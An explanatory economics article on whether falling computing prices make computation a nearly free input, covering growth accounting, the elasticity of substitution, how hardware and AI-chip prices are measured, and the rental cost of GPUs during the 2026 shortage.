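# Is computation a nearly free input? Falling computing prices and economic growth

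## What growth accounting measures and what a near-free input would be

Computation is the arithmetic work that chips do. Firms and households buy it as hardware, as rented machine time or inside an AI service, and its price has been falling for more than a century. Nordhaus (2017) estimates in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Income per person in the United States has kept growing at about 2% a year, roughly its pace since 1870. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), points out that a desktop machine has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive.

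One reading of this record is that computing has become so cheap that its price hardly matters, and that further price falls will do little for growth. Another is that an input whose price keeps collapsing will eventually replace expensive inputs, especially human labour, and that growth will then explode. Judging between these readings requires two concepts from standard economics, growth accounting and the elasticity of substitution.

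### The growth accounting identity

Growth accounting splits the growth of output into the part that comes from using more inputs and a remainder. Hulten (2001), in *Total Factor Productivity*, starts from a plain fact of bookkeeping, that the money buyers pay for output ends up as somebody's income:

value of output = wages × labour + rental price × capital

The rental price here is the cost of using a machine for a year, as distinct from the cost of buying it. In 1957 the economist Robert Solow showed how to get from this identity to a statement about growth:

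growth of output = (labour's share of cost × growth of labour) + (capital's share of cost × growth of capital) + growth of total factor productivity

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output growth that the measured inputs do not explain. Computing is one kind of capital, and growth accountants can measure its contribution separately by giving it its own term, with a share and a growth rate.

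Hulten's figures for American private business between 1948 and 1996 illustrate the growth-accounting identity. Output grew 3.4% a year, labour 1.4% and capital 3.7%. The implied weights are about 65% for labour and 35% for capital, so labour contributed about 0.9 percentage points a year to output growth and capital 1.3. The remaining 1.2 points are TFP growth.

Growth accounting uses cost shares as weights because they stand in for each input's output elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1%. Nobody can observe this elasticity directly, so Solow assumed that firms buy each input until the last unit brings in exactly what it costs. A firm that could earn $1.20 from another dollar of computing would buy more, and a firm that earned only 80 cents would cut back. Where they stop, the price of an input equals the value of what one more unit adds to output.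 Multiplying that price by the quantity in use and dividing by the value of output gives the elasticity. This is also the input's share of cost, which can be calculated from firms' accounts. If computing takes 3% of cost, 10% more computing raises output by about 0.3%.

The cost share converts price changes in the same way. Barro (1998), in *Notes on Growth Accounting*, also derives TFP growth as the share-weighted growth of what the inputs earn. If TFP in the industries that use computers doesn't change while the rental price of computing falls 10% in a year, then with a 3% share, the real earnings of the other inputs can rise by about 0.3%.

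Growth accounting relies on prices to reflect what inputs contribute, which they don't always do. Hulten notes that when firms have market power and charge more than their marginal cost, the remainder is a biased measure of efficiency, and the method can't correct the bias. Barro shows that a similar problem arises when one firm's investment teaches other firms something useful. The investing firm still pays only for its private benefit, so capital's income share understates what capital does for the whole economy, and the difference is counted in TFP. This could well matter for computing, because if cheap calculation helps someone make a discovery that others copy, computing's cost share won't include what the others gain. The economist Moses Abramovitz called the remainder a "measure of our ignorance", by which he meant, among other things, hidden contributions like these and measurement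 error.

### Three things "free" can mean

Economists call something a *free good* if it is so abundant that supply exceeds demand even at a price of zero. Seawater on a beach is a common example, since taking a bucketful leaves plenty for everyone else. A good with a price of zero is not necessarily a free good, because it may still take scarce resources to produce. A shop's free samples take labour and materials to make, and the owner of a free chatbot pays for chips and electricity. Computing has never been free in this sense. When Nordhaus mentions the prospect that quantum machines will make it "essentially free", he means a very low price per operation.

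"Free" can also mean that an input makes up a negligible share of costs. A restaurant pays for its salt, but using less would save it very little money.

"Nearly free" can also mean that further price cuts would have a negligible effect on output. Here, a near-free input is one with a price above zero but a share of cost so small that making it cheaper adds almost nothing to output. A small share and a small effect usually go together, and Hulten's theorem, from a 1978 paper, connects them. As Baqaee (2025) states it in *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy*, under perfect competition, the percentage change in total output equals the percentage change in one producer's efficiency multiplied by the ratio of that producer's sales to GDP. If oil producers become 1% less efficient and oil sales equal 2% of GDP, output falls by 0.02%.

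Two qualifications apply, and for computing both are serious.

The first is that even a small share can matter if the price falls fast enough. If an input has a constant 3% share and its price drops 17% a year, the cost of producing a unit of output falls by a bit more than 0.5% a year. At the 53% rate, the cost falls by 2.2% a year, which is more than the trend growth of American income per person. The 2.2% figure is not an estimate of the actual effect, because much of what firms spend on information technology goes on things whose prices have not fallen nearly that fast. An input whose price falls 53% a year is near-free only if its share is well below 3%.

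The other is that Hulten's theorem holds only for small changes, because large ones change the share itself. Baqaee gives the example of oil, whose sales rose from about 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, after the decade's supply shocks. A further shock of a given size therefore did four times as much damage by 1980. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, calculate that allowing for the changing share raises the estimated loss from the 1970s oil shocks from 0.23% of world output to 0.61%. They also compare Walmart with electricity generation. Each has sales of roughly 4% of American GDP, so the theorem gives them equal importance, yet losing a large part of the electricity supply would hurt far more than losing the same part of Walmart. Baqaee and Farhi find that when inputs are hard to replace, losses are larger than the share implies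 and gains are smaller. A small share therefore measures the value of having a little more of an input, and is a poor guide to the damage from losing it entirely.

### Why a tiny price per operation settles nothing

Spending is price times quantity. If the price of an operation halves and buyers use twice as many, they spend the same amount as before. This can continue even as the price falls to a billionth of a cent. Computing's share of costs then doesn't shrink, so the next halving is worth as much as the last one.

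Buyers of computers have behaved somewhat like this. *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, a late-1990s article in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the quality-adjusted price of computers in the United States fell more than 17% a year between 1975 and 1996. At that rate of decline, purchases have to grow about 20% a year to keep spending level. In the eight sectors that relied on computers most, the stock of computers grew by nearly 20% a year from 1973 to 1991, while hours of labour grew by less than 3%. The match is only rough, because the periods differ and the stock of computers is not the same as annual purchases. Still, it is hard to conclude from these figures that falling prices had made spending on computers negligible.

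Everything turns, then, on how strongly the quantity responds to the price.

### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure that response with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). John Hicks introduced it in 1932, and Joan Robinson arrived at it independently a year later. Hicks wanted a number for "the ease with which the varying factor can be substituted", in words that HET Website's *The Elasticity of Substitution* reproduces alongside the formal definition. In a competitive market it comes to this:

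σ = percentage rise in the quantity of computing relative to other inputs ÷ percentage fall in its relative price

The definition is exact for small changes. For large changes, it means that when the relative price of computing is multiplied by some factor p, the relative quantity is multiplied by p to the power −σ. Relative spending is price times quantity, so it is multiplied by p to the power 1 − σ. If σ is above one, this exponent is negative, and a falling price raises spending on computing relative to everything else. A falling price lowers relative spending if σ is below one and leaves it unchanged if σ is exactly one.

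A production function is a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. The version with the same σ everywhere is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution, or CES, function, which Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow brought into economics in 1961, as Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, recounts. With C for computing and X for all other inputs together, it reads:

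Y = [a·C^ρ + (1 − a)·X^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, and a is a number between zero and one that sets computing's weight in production. As σ approaches zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, so extra computing without extra X adds nothing to output. At σ = 1, the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, in which cost shares stay constant. As σ grows without limit, the inputs become perfect substitutes, and firms buy whichever does the job more cheaply.

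Growth accounting doesn't need σ to measure past growth, because each year's share can be taken from that year's accounts. Predicting the share after another thousandfold fall in price requires assuming a value for σ, explicitly or implicitly. But σ may change. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a set of tasks that substitute poorly for one another, while within any single task a machine can replace a worker completely. As machines improve, they take over more tasks, and the economy as a whole substitutes capital for labour more readily than the σ between tasks would imply. Assuming a constant σ is therefore safest when computing has a fixed set of uses.

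### A 90% fall in price

Suppose computing takes 3% of total cost. This is the right order of magnitude, since a chart in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) shows information technology at a few percent of value added. Now suppose the price of computing falls 90% relative to other inputs, so p is 0.1. Before the fall, the ratio of spending on computing to spending on everything else is 3/97, or 0.031. If σ is 0.5, the fall multiplies this ratio by 0.1 to the power 0.5, or 0.32, which brings it to just under 0.01. If σ is 1.5, the fall multiplies it by 3.2, which brings it to almost 0.1. The table converts these ratios back into shares, adds a second 90% fall, and shows how much each fall reduces the cost of a unit of output when other input prices stay the same.

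| σ | Relative quantity of computing after one fall | Share after one fall | Share after two falls | Cut in unit cost from the first fall | Cut in unit cost from the second fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 1% | 0.3% | 4% | 1% |
| 1 | 10 times | 3% | 3% | 7% | 7% |
| 1.5 | 32 times | 9% | 24% | 12% | 30% |

If σ is 0.5, computing is on its way to becoming near-free. Even a price of zero would cut unit cost by only 6%, and most of that cut has already come from the first 90% fall in price. Conversable Economist makes a similar argument about software, which accounts for about 2% of the American economy. If all software were free, the gain in output would still be finite. This holds when σ is below one, but at one or above, the CES formula puts no limit on the gain.

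With σ at 1.5, each price fall is worth more than the one before. After the third fall, computing would account for about half of all costs. But its initial share is 3%, the same as in the other two rows, so that figure alone can't be used to tell which row describes the economy.

Nordhaus takes both cases to their limits. The economy, he writes, "does not run on bits alone"; it also needs labour, energy and materials. If information substitutes poorly for these, its share of cost tends to zero and improvements in it eventually stop mattering, whereas if it substitutes well, its share tends to one and growth accelerates. If computing takes over the economy, then, most of the world's spending will go on it, however little a single operation costs, so it cannot also be a negligible expense. People discussing AI often describe it as both, too cheap to be worth counting and about to do most of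 the economy's work.

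## How the price of computing hardware is measured

Standard computations aren't sold individually, so economists have to construct a price from the work a machine does, the cost of using it for an hour, and the rise in other prices over the same years. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) did this for 253 devices, from nineteenth-century calculators to the personal computers of 2006, and compared them with pencil-and-paper arithmetic.

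### Building a price for a standard computation

In Nordhaus's series, a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two such numbers in 80 seconds has a computing power of one. Almost every commercial machine before the Second World War could only add, so he rates those machines by how long they took to add. For machines from the war until about 1975, he uses a formula by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, which combines calculating speed with memory, word length and the time needed to get data in and out. For later machines, he uses benchmark scores, which come from timing a fixed set of programs on each computer. One widely used set, SPEC2000, includes programs that compress files, play chess and model the spread of air pollution. He links these measures into a single scale, on which the VAX 11/780, a minicomputer of the late 1970s that engineers use as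 a yardstick, has a computing power of about 150 million.

Nordhaus spreads a computer's purchase price over its hours of use because the machine lasts for years. He assumes that the owner needs a return of 10% a year, that the computer loses 10% of its value each year, and that it runs for 2,000 hours a year. Under these assumptions, a $1,000 computer costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour, plus electricity and other running costs. If it performs a trillion standard computations a second, a million computations cost about 28 trillionths of a dollar, excluding running costs.

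Computers probably lose value faster than 10% a year. With depreciation at 30%, the same machine would cost $400 a year, and the price of a computation would double. But if the error is the same in every decade, it doesn't affect how fast the price falls, and a factor of two is small compared with the changes in the series.

The last step is to divide by the price index for GDP, which removes general inflation. A million standard computations by hand took 278 hours and cost $458 in 2006 prices. By 2006 a computer did them for about 60 trillionths of a dollar, a fall by a factor of roughly seven trillion since 1850. Relative to wages, the fall is larger, a factor of 73 trillion, because wages rose much more than prices did. Little of this happened before the Second World War, when computing improved by about 3% a year, which Nordhaus thinks was close to the average for the whole economy. Using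 a statistical test, he dates the break in the trend to 1944, give or take a few years.

### What "53% a year" means

Published rates of decline come in three forms that are easy to confuse. If a dollar buys twice as much computing as it did a year ago, performance per dollar has risen 100%, the price has fallen 50%, and the logarithmic rate of change, which many economists prefer for fast-moving series, is 69%. Nordhaus gives logarithmic rates in his 2007 history, and the table converts his estimates for each period.

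| Period | Logarithmic rate, per year | Rise in computation per dollar | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 57% | 36% |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 53% | 35% |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 44% | 30% |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 24% | 19% |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 110% | 52% |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 84% | 46% |

Nordhaus's later work on the economic singularity gives a figure of 53% a year, which is supposed to be a fall in price. The 2015 working paper gives this figure for 1940–2012. He kept it in the 2017 revision and the published 2021 article but extended the period to 2014.

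The 53% figure can't be an annual fall in price, but it fits as annual growth in computation per dollar, which means the price fell by about 35% a year. A price that fell 53% a year for 72 years would shrink by a factor of more than 10²³, while the vertical axis of the chart in the 2015 paper spans a factor of only 10¹⁶ for the whole period since 1850. If computation per dollar grew 53% a year, a dollar would buy about 20 trillion times as much after 72 years. The price per million computations would then fall from about $26, the median for devices of the 1940s, to roughly a trillionth of a dollar, which is where the axis ends. The medians in the 2007 history show a similar fall of about 36% a year from the 1940s to 2000–2006.

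The correction reduces how much cheaper computing could have contributed to growth. If computing stays at 3% of costs, its falling price lowers unit cost by about 1.3% a year instead of 2.2%.

The series links benchmarks as different as hand arithmetic and chess programs, so errors could build up along it. As a direct check, the economist Ray Fair ran a test for Nordhaus on a Dell computer, which did 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds and a trillion additions in 315 seconds. By that test the computer was 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion times in the chained series. Linking different benchmarks had evidently not caused much drift, at least for arithmetic.

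Prices are harder to compare over time for uses other than arithmetic. No amount of money in 1900 would have bought a weather simulation, so a price index for today's uses would have fallen even faster than the one for arithmetic. Nordhaus also leaves out the cost and the contribution of software and networks. Benchmarks disagree too. Over 1992–2002, performance per dollar improved by 52% a year in logarithmic terms on a test based on ordinary office programs, against 62% on Nordhaus's own measure.

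### Two ways to follow the price of a changing product

Statistical agencies need price indexes every month or quarter for thousands of products currently on sale. They usually use a matched-model index, which compares the price of each identical product in two periods and averages the changes. A hedonic index instead uses a regression to estimate how price depends on a product's characteristics, then measures how much the price of a given set of characteristics has changed.

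A hypothetical example shows when the two agree. In year one a firm sells chip A, with a speed of 100, for $200 and chip B, with a speed of 200, for $400. In year two it launches chips C and D, which are twice as fast as A and B respectively and have the same launch prices. The firm can either cut the prices of its old chips to keep them competitive or leave them unchanged.

| | Speed | Price in year one | Year two, old chips cut | Year two, old prices kept |
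|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip A | 100 | $200 | $100 | $200 |
| Chip B | 200 | $400 | $200 | $400 |
| Chip C | 200 | not on sale | $200 | $200 |
| Chip D | 400 | not on sale | $400 | $400 |
| Matched-model index | | | −50% | 0% |
| Hedonic index, all chips on sale | | | −50% | −19% |
| Hedonic index, new chips only | | | −50% | −50% |

The matched-model index can use only A and B, since C and D have no price in year one. If competition from the new chips leads the firm to cut the prices of A and B, the index captures the fall in the price of computing. If the firm leaves those prices unchanged, the index stays flat. The same thing happens in year three, when C and D are the old chips, so the index can stay flat even while computing power per dollar keeps doubling.

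The hedonic index comes from this regression, in which d captures the change between the two years:

log price = a + b × log speed + d × (1 in year two, 0 in year one)

The quality-adjusted price change is e^d − 1. When old chips keep their prices, the regression includes two chips of the same speed in the same year, B at $400 and C at $200, and its estimate is a compromise between them, a fall of 19%. Leaving out the old chips gives a fall of 50%. The more accurate figure depends on what customers buy. If nobody pays $400 for B once C is available, B's list price reflects no sales, and 50% is right. A hedonic method therefore needs prices that buyers actually pay, or weights that reflect sales.

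The World Economic Forum's *How fast are semiconductor prices falling?* (2015) summarises research by the economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, who found that by 2006 the posted price of a given Intel processor no longer tended to fall after faster ones came out. The official index then showed prices falling more slowly while processors were still improving. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the American Producer Price Index (PPI), dates the change in Intel's pricing to 2009.

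In *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (2018), the Bureau announced that it would use a regression of this kind for desktop processors. The candidate characteristics include the number of cores, clock frequency, memory cache and power use. The Bureau always includes a PassMark benchmark score, because a benchmark can pick up improvements that the other characteristics miss. The first estimate, from 81 observations, was a price rise of 0.7% in a quarter. But the standard error was about 6 percentage points, so the data were consistent with anything from a fall of 11% to a rise of 13%. A price falling 35% a year drops about 10% a quarter, which is just inside that range, so it is hardly possible to distinguish flat prices from the long-run rate of decline using one quarter's estimate.

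### How far official indexes understate the fall

The error in official figures extends well beyond Intel's processors. In *ICT Prices and ICT Services* (2017), David Byrne of the Federal Reserve Board and Carol Corrado of the Conference Board assembled new price indexes for a range of equipment and compared them with the official ones. The table gives the annual price changes they report for three kinds of computing hardware.

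| | New index, 1994–2004 | Official, 1994–2004 | New index, 2004–2014 | Official, 2004–2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers | −29.4% | −22.2% | −26.1% | −10.7% |
| Storage | −49.2% | −13.3% | −26.1% | −4.7% |
| Personal computers | −30.3% | −25.1% | −23.7% | −9.6% |

For servers and personal computers, the gap between the official and new price indexes was modest in the first decade but wide in the second. Between 2008 and 2014, the official index for personal computers fell 4.4% a year, while the new one fell 19.1%. Hardware prices did fall more slowly than in the 1990s, but much of the apparent sharp slowdown came from how the agencies measured prices.

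These differences compound, so that over 2004–2014 the price of a server of given quality fell to about a third of its initial level according to the official index, and to about a twentieth according to the new one. Statisticians work out how much equipment firms bought by dividing the dollars spent by the price index. If firms had spent the same amount on servers in both years, the official index would imply a threefold rise in purchases, and the new one a twentyfold rise. Computing's share of spending doesn't depend on which index is right, because it is calculated from the dollars spent.

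*Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues, 2025) finds the same kind of error by comparing consumer price indexes with the producer and import indexes for the same industries. In industries where technology changes quickly, the consumer indexes show less inflation. The paper estimates that official statistics understate productivity growth in durable manufacturing, which includes computers, by 1.7 percentage points a year.

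Part of the gap between Nordhaus's series and the official ones exists because they measure different things, not because either is mistaken. The official index for computers and peripherals fell about 16% a year after inflation over 1990–2004 (converted from a logarithmic rate), while his price of computing power fell about 44% a year over 1990–2002. A firm that wants computation has to buy a whole machine. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218, and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. The other $591 paid for disks, ports, software, assembly and a case, whose prices were not falling nearly as fast. If the processor's price fell by a third and everything else stayed the same, the computer's price would fall by 9%.

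Raw computation is also a small part of what firms spend on information technology. According to Byrne and Corrado, computing equipment made up only 14% of American investment in information and communication technology by 2014, and software made up much of the rest. Their own price index for packaged software fell 7% a year from 2004 to 2014.

### From processors to graphics chips since 2000

The long series stops before two large changes in hardware. Until about 2004, engineers could fit more transistors on a chip without increasing its power consumption. When that ended, clock speeds stalled, and manufacturers began adding cores, separate processing units that work in parallel. Meanwhile, graphics processing units (GPUs), made for video games, proved well suited to machine learning, which consists largely of arithmetic that a chip can do in parallel.

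In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended the measurement to 2022. For ordinary processors, they matched scores on the SPEC benchmarks with launch prices from websites that track chips. For GPUs, they used data on operations per second per dollar. For cloud services, they used the hourly price of renting two popular kinds of machine from Amazon in Britain, adjusted for the speed of the hardware. They report rates in base-10 logarithms. Converted to percentages, these show that the price of computation on ordinary processors fell by about 36% a year in 2000–2005, 19% in 2005–2015 and 3% in 2015–2022. For GPUs it fell by 28% a year from 2006 to 2015 and 17% after that. Cloud prices fell fastest around late 2013, when new competitors entered the British market, and more slowly from the mid-2010s.

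Combining the two kinds of chip requires a weight for each, and nobody has good data on how much computing runs on which. Coyle and Hampton try three assumptions. In the first, GPUs account for 1% of computing in 2006 and their share grows 10% a year, to about 5% by the end of the period. In the second, the share grows 30% a year and reaches about half. The third uses the mix in the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, where the GPU share ends at 45%. Compounded over 2000–2022, their rates imply that computation became roughly 100 times cheaper under the first assumption, 290 times under the second and 240 times under the third. The official semiconductor index they use for comparison, which also covers parts such as wafers and heat sinks, implies that prices fell by a factor of less than three.

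The timing of the slowdown also depends on the weight given to GPUs. Coyle and Hampton conclude that progress slowed only in the mid-2010s, a decade too late to explain the slowdown in productivity growth that began in the mid-2000s. Their estimates support a slowdown after 2015 if GPUs have a small weight. But with the largest weight, the price falls almost as fast in 2015–2022 (17% a year) as in 2005–2015 (19%). Under all three assumptions, the sharpest break comes in 2005, when the annual fall slows from about 36% to about 20%. So the decline in computing prices may have slowed at about the same time as productivity growth. The series does show that computing kept getting cheaper, and a fall of 19% a year halves the price in a little over three years.

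### The price of AI chips

For the chips that now do most AI work, the best current figures come from Epoch AI, a research organisation. For 24 chip models, it divides the total computing performance of the units sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, performance per dollar grew about 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), so the price of a given amount of performance fell about 33% a year (26% to 40%). Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard still gave the 49% figure in November 2026.

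This is close to the 35% average for 1940–2014 and well above the rate for ordinary processors after 2015. A comparison over nine years gives a similar rate. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in volume in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as the company's P100 did at launch in 2016, but has roughly 200 times the performance. It therefore provides 37 times the performance per dollar, a gain of about 49% a year.

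Progress was uneven, however. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. A matched-model index tracks the price of the same chip over time. For the earlier H100, Epoch AI puts that price at $30,000 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025, a fall of about 7% a year. But the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 91% more performance in 2025 than in 2024. Nearly all of that gain came from new models, which a matched-model index leaves out when they arrive.

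Dividing total performance by total spending avoids that problem, but the result changes when the mix of buyers changes, even if no price does. Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with American export controls on sales to China, offered about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Buyers spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025 and almost nothing by the third. Leaving the H20 out of the first-quarter figures raises average performance per dollar by about 9%, so the fall in H20 sales accounts for a small part of that year's improvement.

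Profit margins also affect the comparison. Google's and Amazon's own chips look two to three times as cost-effective as Nvidia's best, partly because Epoch AI values them at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, which excludes the margin an outside customer would pay. The price of computation can therefore fall because engineering improves or because a buyer avoids Nvidia's margin. Growth accounting treats these differently, since only better engineering reduces the real resources each computation uses.

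Official US statistics are very different. YCharts' *US Producer Price Index*, which republishes Bureau of Labor Statistics data, shows that semiconductor prices fell 3.5% over the year to November 2025. FRED's *Private fixed investment, chained price index* shows that the prices firms paid for computers and peripheral equipment, adjusted for quality, rose 5% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, to 8% above their 2017 average.

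Some of the recent rise is probably genuine. An economist at the Richmond Fed finds that spending on AI and data centres has noticeably pushed up both producer and consumer inflation. But the methods behind the official figures may miss some of the improvement in quality. *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* (2024) describes hedonic estimates for desktop, notebook and server processors, but not for graphics or AI chips. For personal computers in the consumer price index, the Bureau of Labor Statistics adjusts for quality by adding up the cost of components, including the processor, memory and video card. This method values a better part at its price, regardless of its performance. Federal Reserve staff (2026) who track the AI build-out take their unit costs of computing for selected chips from Epoch AI.

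### Peak speed and useful work

The AI figures use the peak speed in the manufacturer's specifications, which a chip reaches only while data arrive as fast as its arithmetic circuits can use them. Epoch AI acknowledges that real performance can differ substantially from the specification, depending on software, the design of the AI model, memory bandwidth and the network between chips.

A constant shortfall from peak speed would not change the trend. If every chip ran at 40% of its peak, computation would cost two and a half times as much as the specifications imply, but its price would fall just as fast. The rate is wrong only if the shortfall changes. If arithmetic improved faster than memory, and the usable share of peak speed fell from 40% to 30% over three years, useful performance per dollar would grow about 35% a year instead of 49%, and the price would fall 26% a year instead of 33%.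 Even then, the price would halve in less than two and a half years.

Supercomputers presented the same difficulty earlier. The speed of the world's fastest machine grew 87% a year from 1993 to 2006, faster than the speed of the smaller computers in Nordhaus's sample, but he suspected that builders had tuned their machines to the benchmark. A standard IBM supercomputer of 2002 cost about 34 times as much per unit of rated performance as a Dell personal computer of 2004. Buyers presumably paid more because many problems are hard to split across thousands of cheap machines.

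Differences in numerical precision, by contrast, can make published trends understate the gains in computing per dollar. Chips do arithmetic faster with shorter, less precise numbers, which are often good enough for AI models. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only operations on 32-bit numbers, so it misses the extra speed of newer GPUs in less precise formats. Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the length of the numbers in bits. By that measure, 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers equal 2,000 trillion on 8-bit numbers. But for an AI model that works equally well with 8 bits, the second chip does twice as much useful work, so a trend based on this measure understates the gain from switching to 8 bits.

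Tests that time real programs are the best answer to the objection, and they show that the price of computing depends a good deal on the job. The SPEC scores in Coyle and Hampton measure both how quickly a computer finishes one task and how quickly it gets through many at once. From 2015 to 2022, the price of running many integer tasks at once, such as compressing files or searching databases, fell about 11% a year. The price of running a single task in floating-point arithmetic, which scientific models use, rose about 15% a year, perhaps because demand from AI and other heavy users pushed up the price of chips that do it well. Computing has therefore become steadily cheaper for a firm whose work divides into many parallel pieces, but it may have become more expensive for one that is waiting for a single long calculation.

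## What it costs to rent a chip: depreciation, falling prices and shortage

Growth accounting needs the price of using a machine for a year. A rental market gives this price directly, unlike a chip's purchase price, and many AI companies rent their chips, by the hour or on contracts that run for years. These rents rose for most of 2026, even though new chips kept offering more performance per dollar. Whether that interrupts the long decline in computing prices depends on what rents would have been without a shortage.

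### The user cost formula

Suppose a firm buys a chip for $30,000, uses it for a year and sells it. During that year its $30,000 could have earned a return elsewhere. The firm also sells the chip for less than it paid, partly because the chip has aged and partly because new chips with the same performance have become cheaper. Call the purchase price P, the required return r, the loss of value from ageing δ (depreciation), and the expected fall in the price of a new chip of the same performance f. The owner breaks even if the rent equals the purchase price plus the required return, minus the resale price:

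user cost = P × (1 + r) − P × (1 − δ) × (1 − f)

Multiplied out, this is P × (r + δ + f − δ × f). Economists usually drop the last term, which is small over short periods, and write:

user cost = purchase price × (required return + depreciation + expected rate of price fall)

With the 10% return and 10% depreciation that Nordhaus assumed, and no change in chip prices, a year's use of the chip costs $6,000. If prices fall 33% a year, the rate that Epoch AI finds for AI chips, a year's use costs $14,910 by the exact formula and $15,900 by the simpler one. The expected fall adds so much because the firm could instead wait a year and buy the same performance for $20,100, which is $9,900 less than it costs today.

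A falling price therefore raises the cost of a year's use relative to the purchase price, but computing still gets cheaper over time. A firm that buys the same performance a year later pays $20,100, and its user cost is $9,990, a third less than the first firm's. Rent and purchase price fall at the same rate as long as r, δ and f stay the same. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026) infer in *Is Software Eating the World?* that in a competitive market the fall in rents is a good guide to the fall in purchase prices. This helps when firms buy computing as a cloud service and never see a purchase price.

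The main formula in that paper has a minus sign in front of the price-fall term, which must be a mistake. One of its footnotes gives the cost in nominal terms and subtracts the rate of change of the purchase price. That rate is negative when the price is falling, so subtracting it adds to the cost. With the minus sign, the main formula would give a negative rent on the $30,000 chip, about −$3,900.

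### How fast AI chips lose value

The table covers the same chip over five years, with prices still falling 33% a year. The hourly rents are for a chip that is never idle, and they exclude the server, the building, the network and electricity. The last two columns show the chip's value in its owner's accounts if the owner wrote off an equal amount each year, over six years or over four.

| Year of use | Market value at start | Break-even rent for the year | Rent per hour | Book value, six-year life | Book value, four-year life |
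|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $30,000 | $14,910 | $1.70 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 2 | $18,090 | $8,990 | $1.03 | $25,000 | $22,500 |
| 3 | $10,910 | $5,420 | $0.62 | $20,000 | $15,000 |
| 4 | $6,580 | $3,270 | $0.37 | $15,000 | $7,500 |
| 5 | $3,970 | $1,970 | $0.23 | $10,000 | $0 |

Companies that rent out AI chips use both of these schedules. CoreWeave writes its chips off over six years and Nebius over four, according to Bizety's *GPU Depreciation*. Six years is now the usual schedule for AI cloud hardware, according to theCUBE Research. At the start of the fourth year, the chip in the example has a book value under the six-year schedule of more than twice what it would sell for. DSHR (2025), a technology blog, uses Paul Butler's depreciation curves for bitcoin-mining machines to argue that equal yearly write-offs overstate the value of hardware that is old but still worth running.

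A chip can lose value quickly and still have a long working life. TheCUBE Research describes a "value cascade" in which owners move older chips from training AI models to less demanding work, which makes their economic life two to three times as long as their time in training. A chip in its fifth year may run all day and still earn very little. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that a chip's life ends when power and cooling cost more than customers will pay for its output, regardless of its value in the accounts. New products make this happen sooner. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) describes a yearly release cycle, with Vera Rubin shipping now, Vera Rubin Ultra following in 2027 and Feynman in 2028.

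Borrowing costs affect the user cost of a chip far less than the expected fall in chip prices does. Rike and Buchanan (2026) report in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* that CoreWeave pays 7% on most of its debt, while buyers of its ordinary bonds now want 15% to 16%. If the required return in the example rises from 7% to 15%, the first year's user cost rises 17%, from $14,010 to $16,410.

### Why rents can rise while hardware gets cheaper

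User cost determines the rent only when owners have time to add chips or stop buying them. According to *AI Token Futures Market* (Xing, 2026), building a data centre takes 18 to 36 months and expanding chip production takes about 24. If demand jumps, the number of working chips hardly changes at first, so the rent rises until enough customers drop out. If demand drops, owners keep renting out their chips at any price above the running cost. The rent can therefore be well above or below user cost for a year or two. Any amount above user cost is a scarcity rent, a payment that exists only because supply can't expand in time.

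Performance per dollar can keep improving during a shortage, but a customer who can't get a new chip, or has nowhere to plug it in, doesn't benefit until someone installs one.

In percentage terms, a shortage raises owners' earnings most on old chips. Suppose a new chip rents for $3 an hour, and an old chip that does a third of the work rents for $1 and costs 40 cents an hour to run. If a shortage doubles the price of computing, the old chip rents for $2, and its owner's earnings after running costs rise from 60 cents an hour to $1.60. Owners then have good reason to keep machines they would otherwise have scrapped.

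### The rise in rents during 2026

The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in *The Great GPU Shortage* in April 2026 that six months earlier, most observers had assumed GPU rents would fall steeply. By April, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online until August or September. The rent of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *gpu depreciation*, an anonymous wiki page that cites SemiAnalysis's index.

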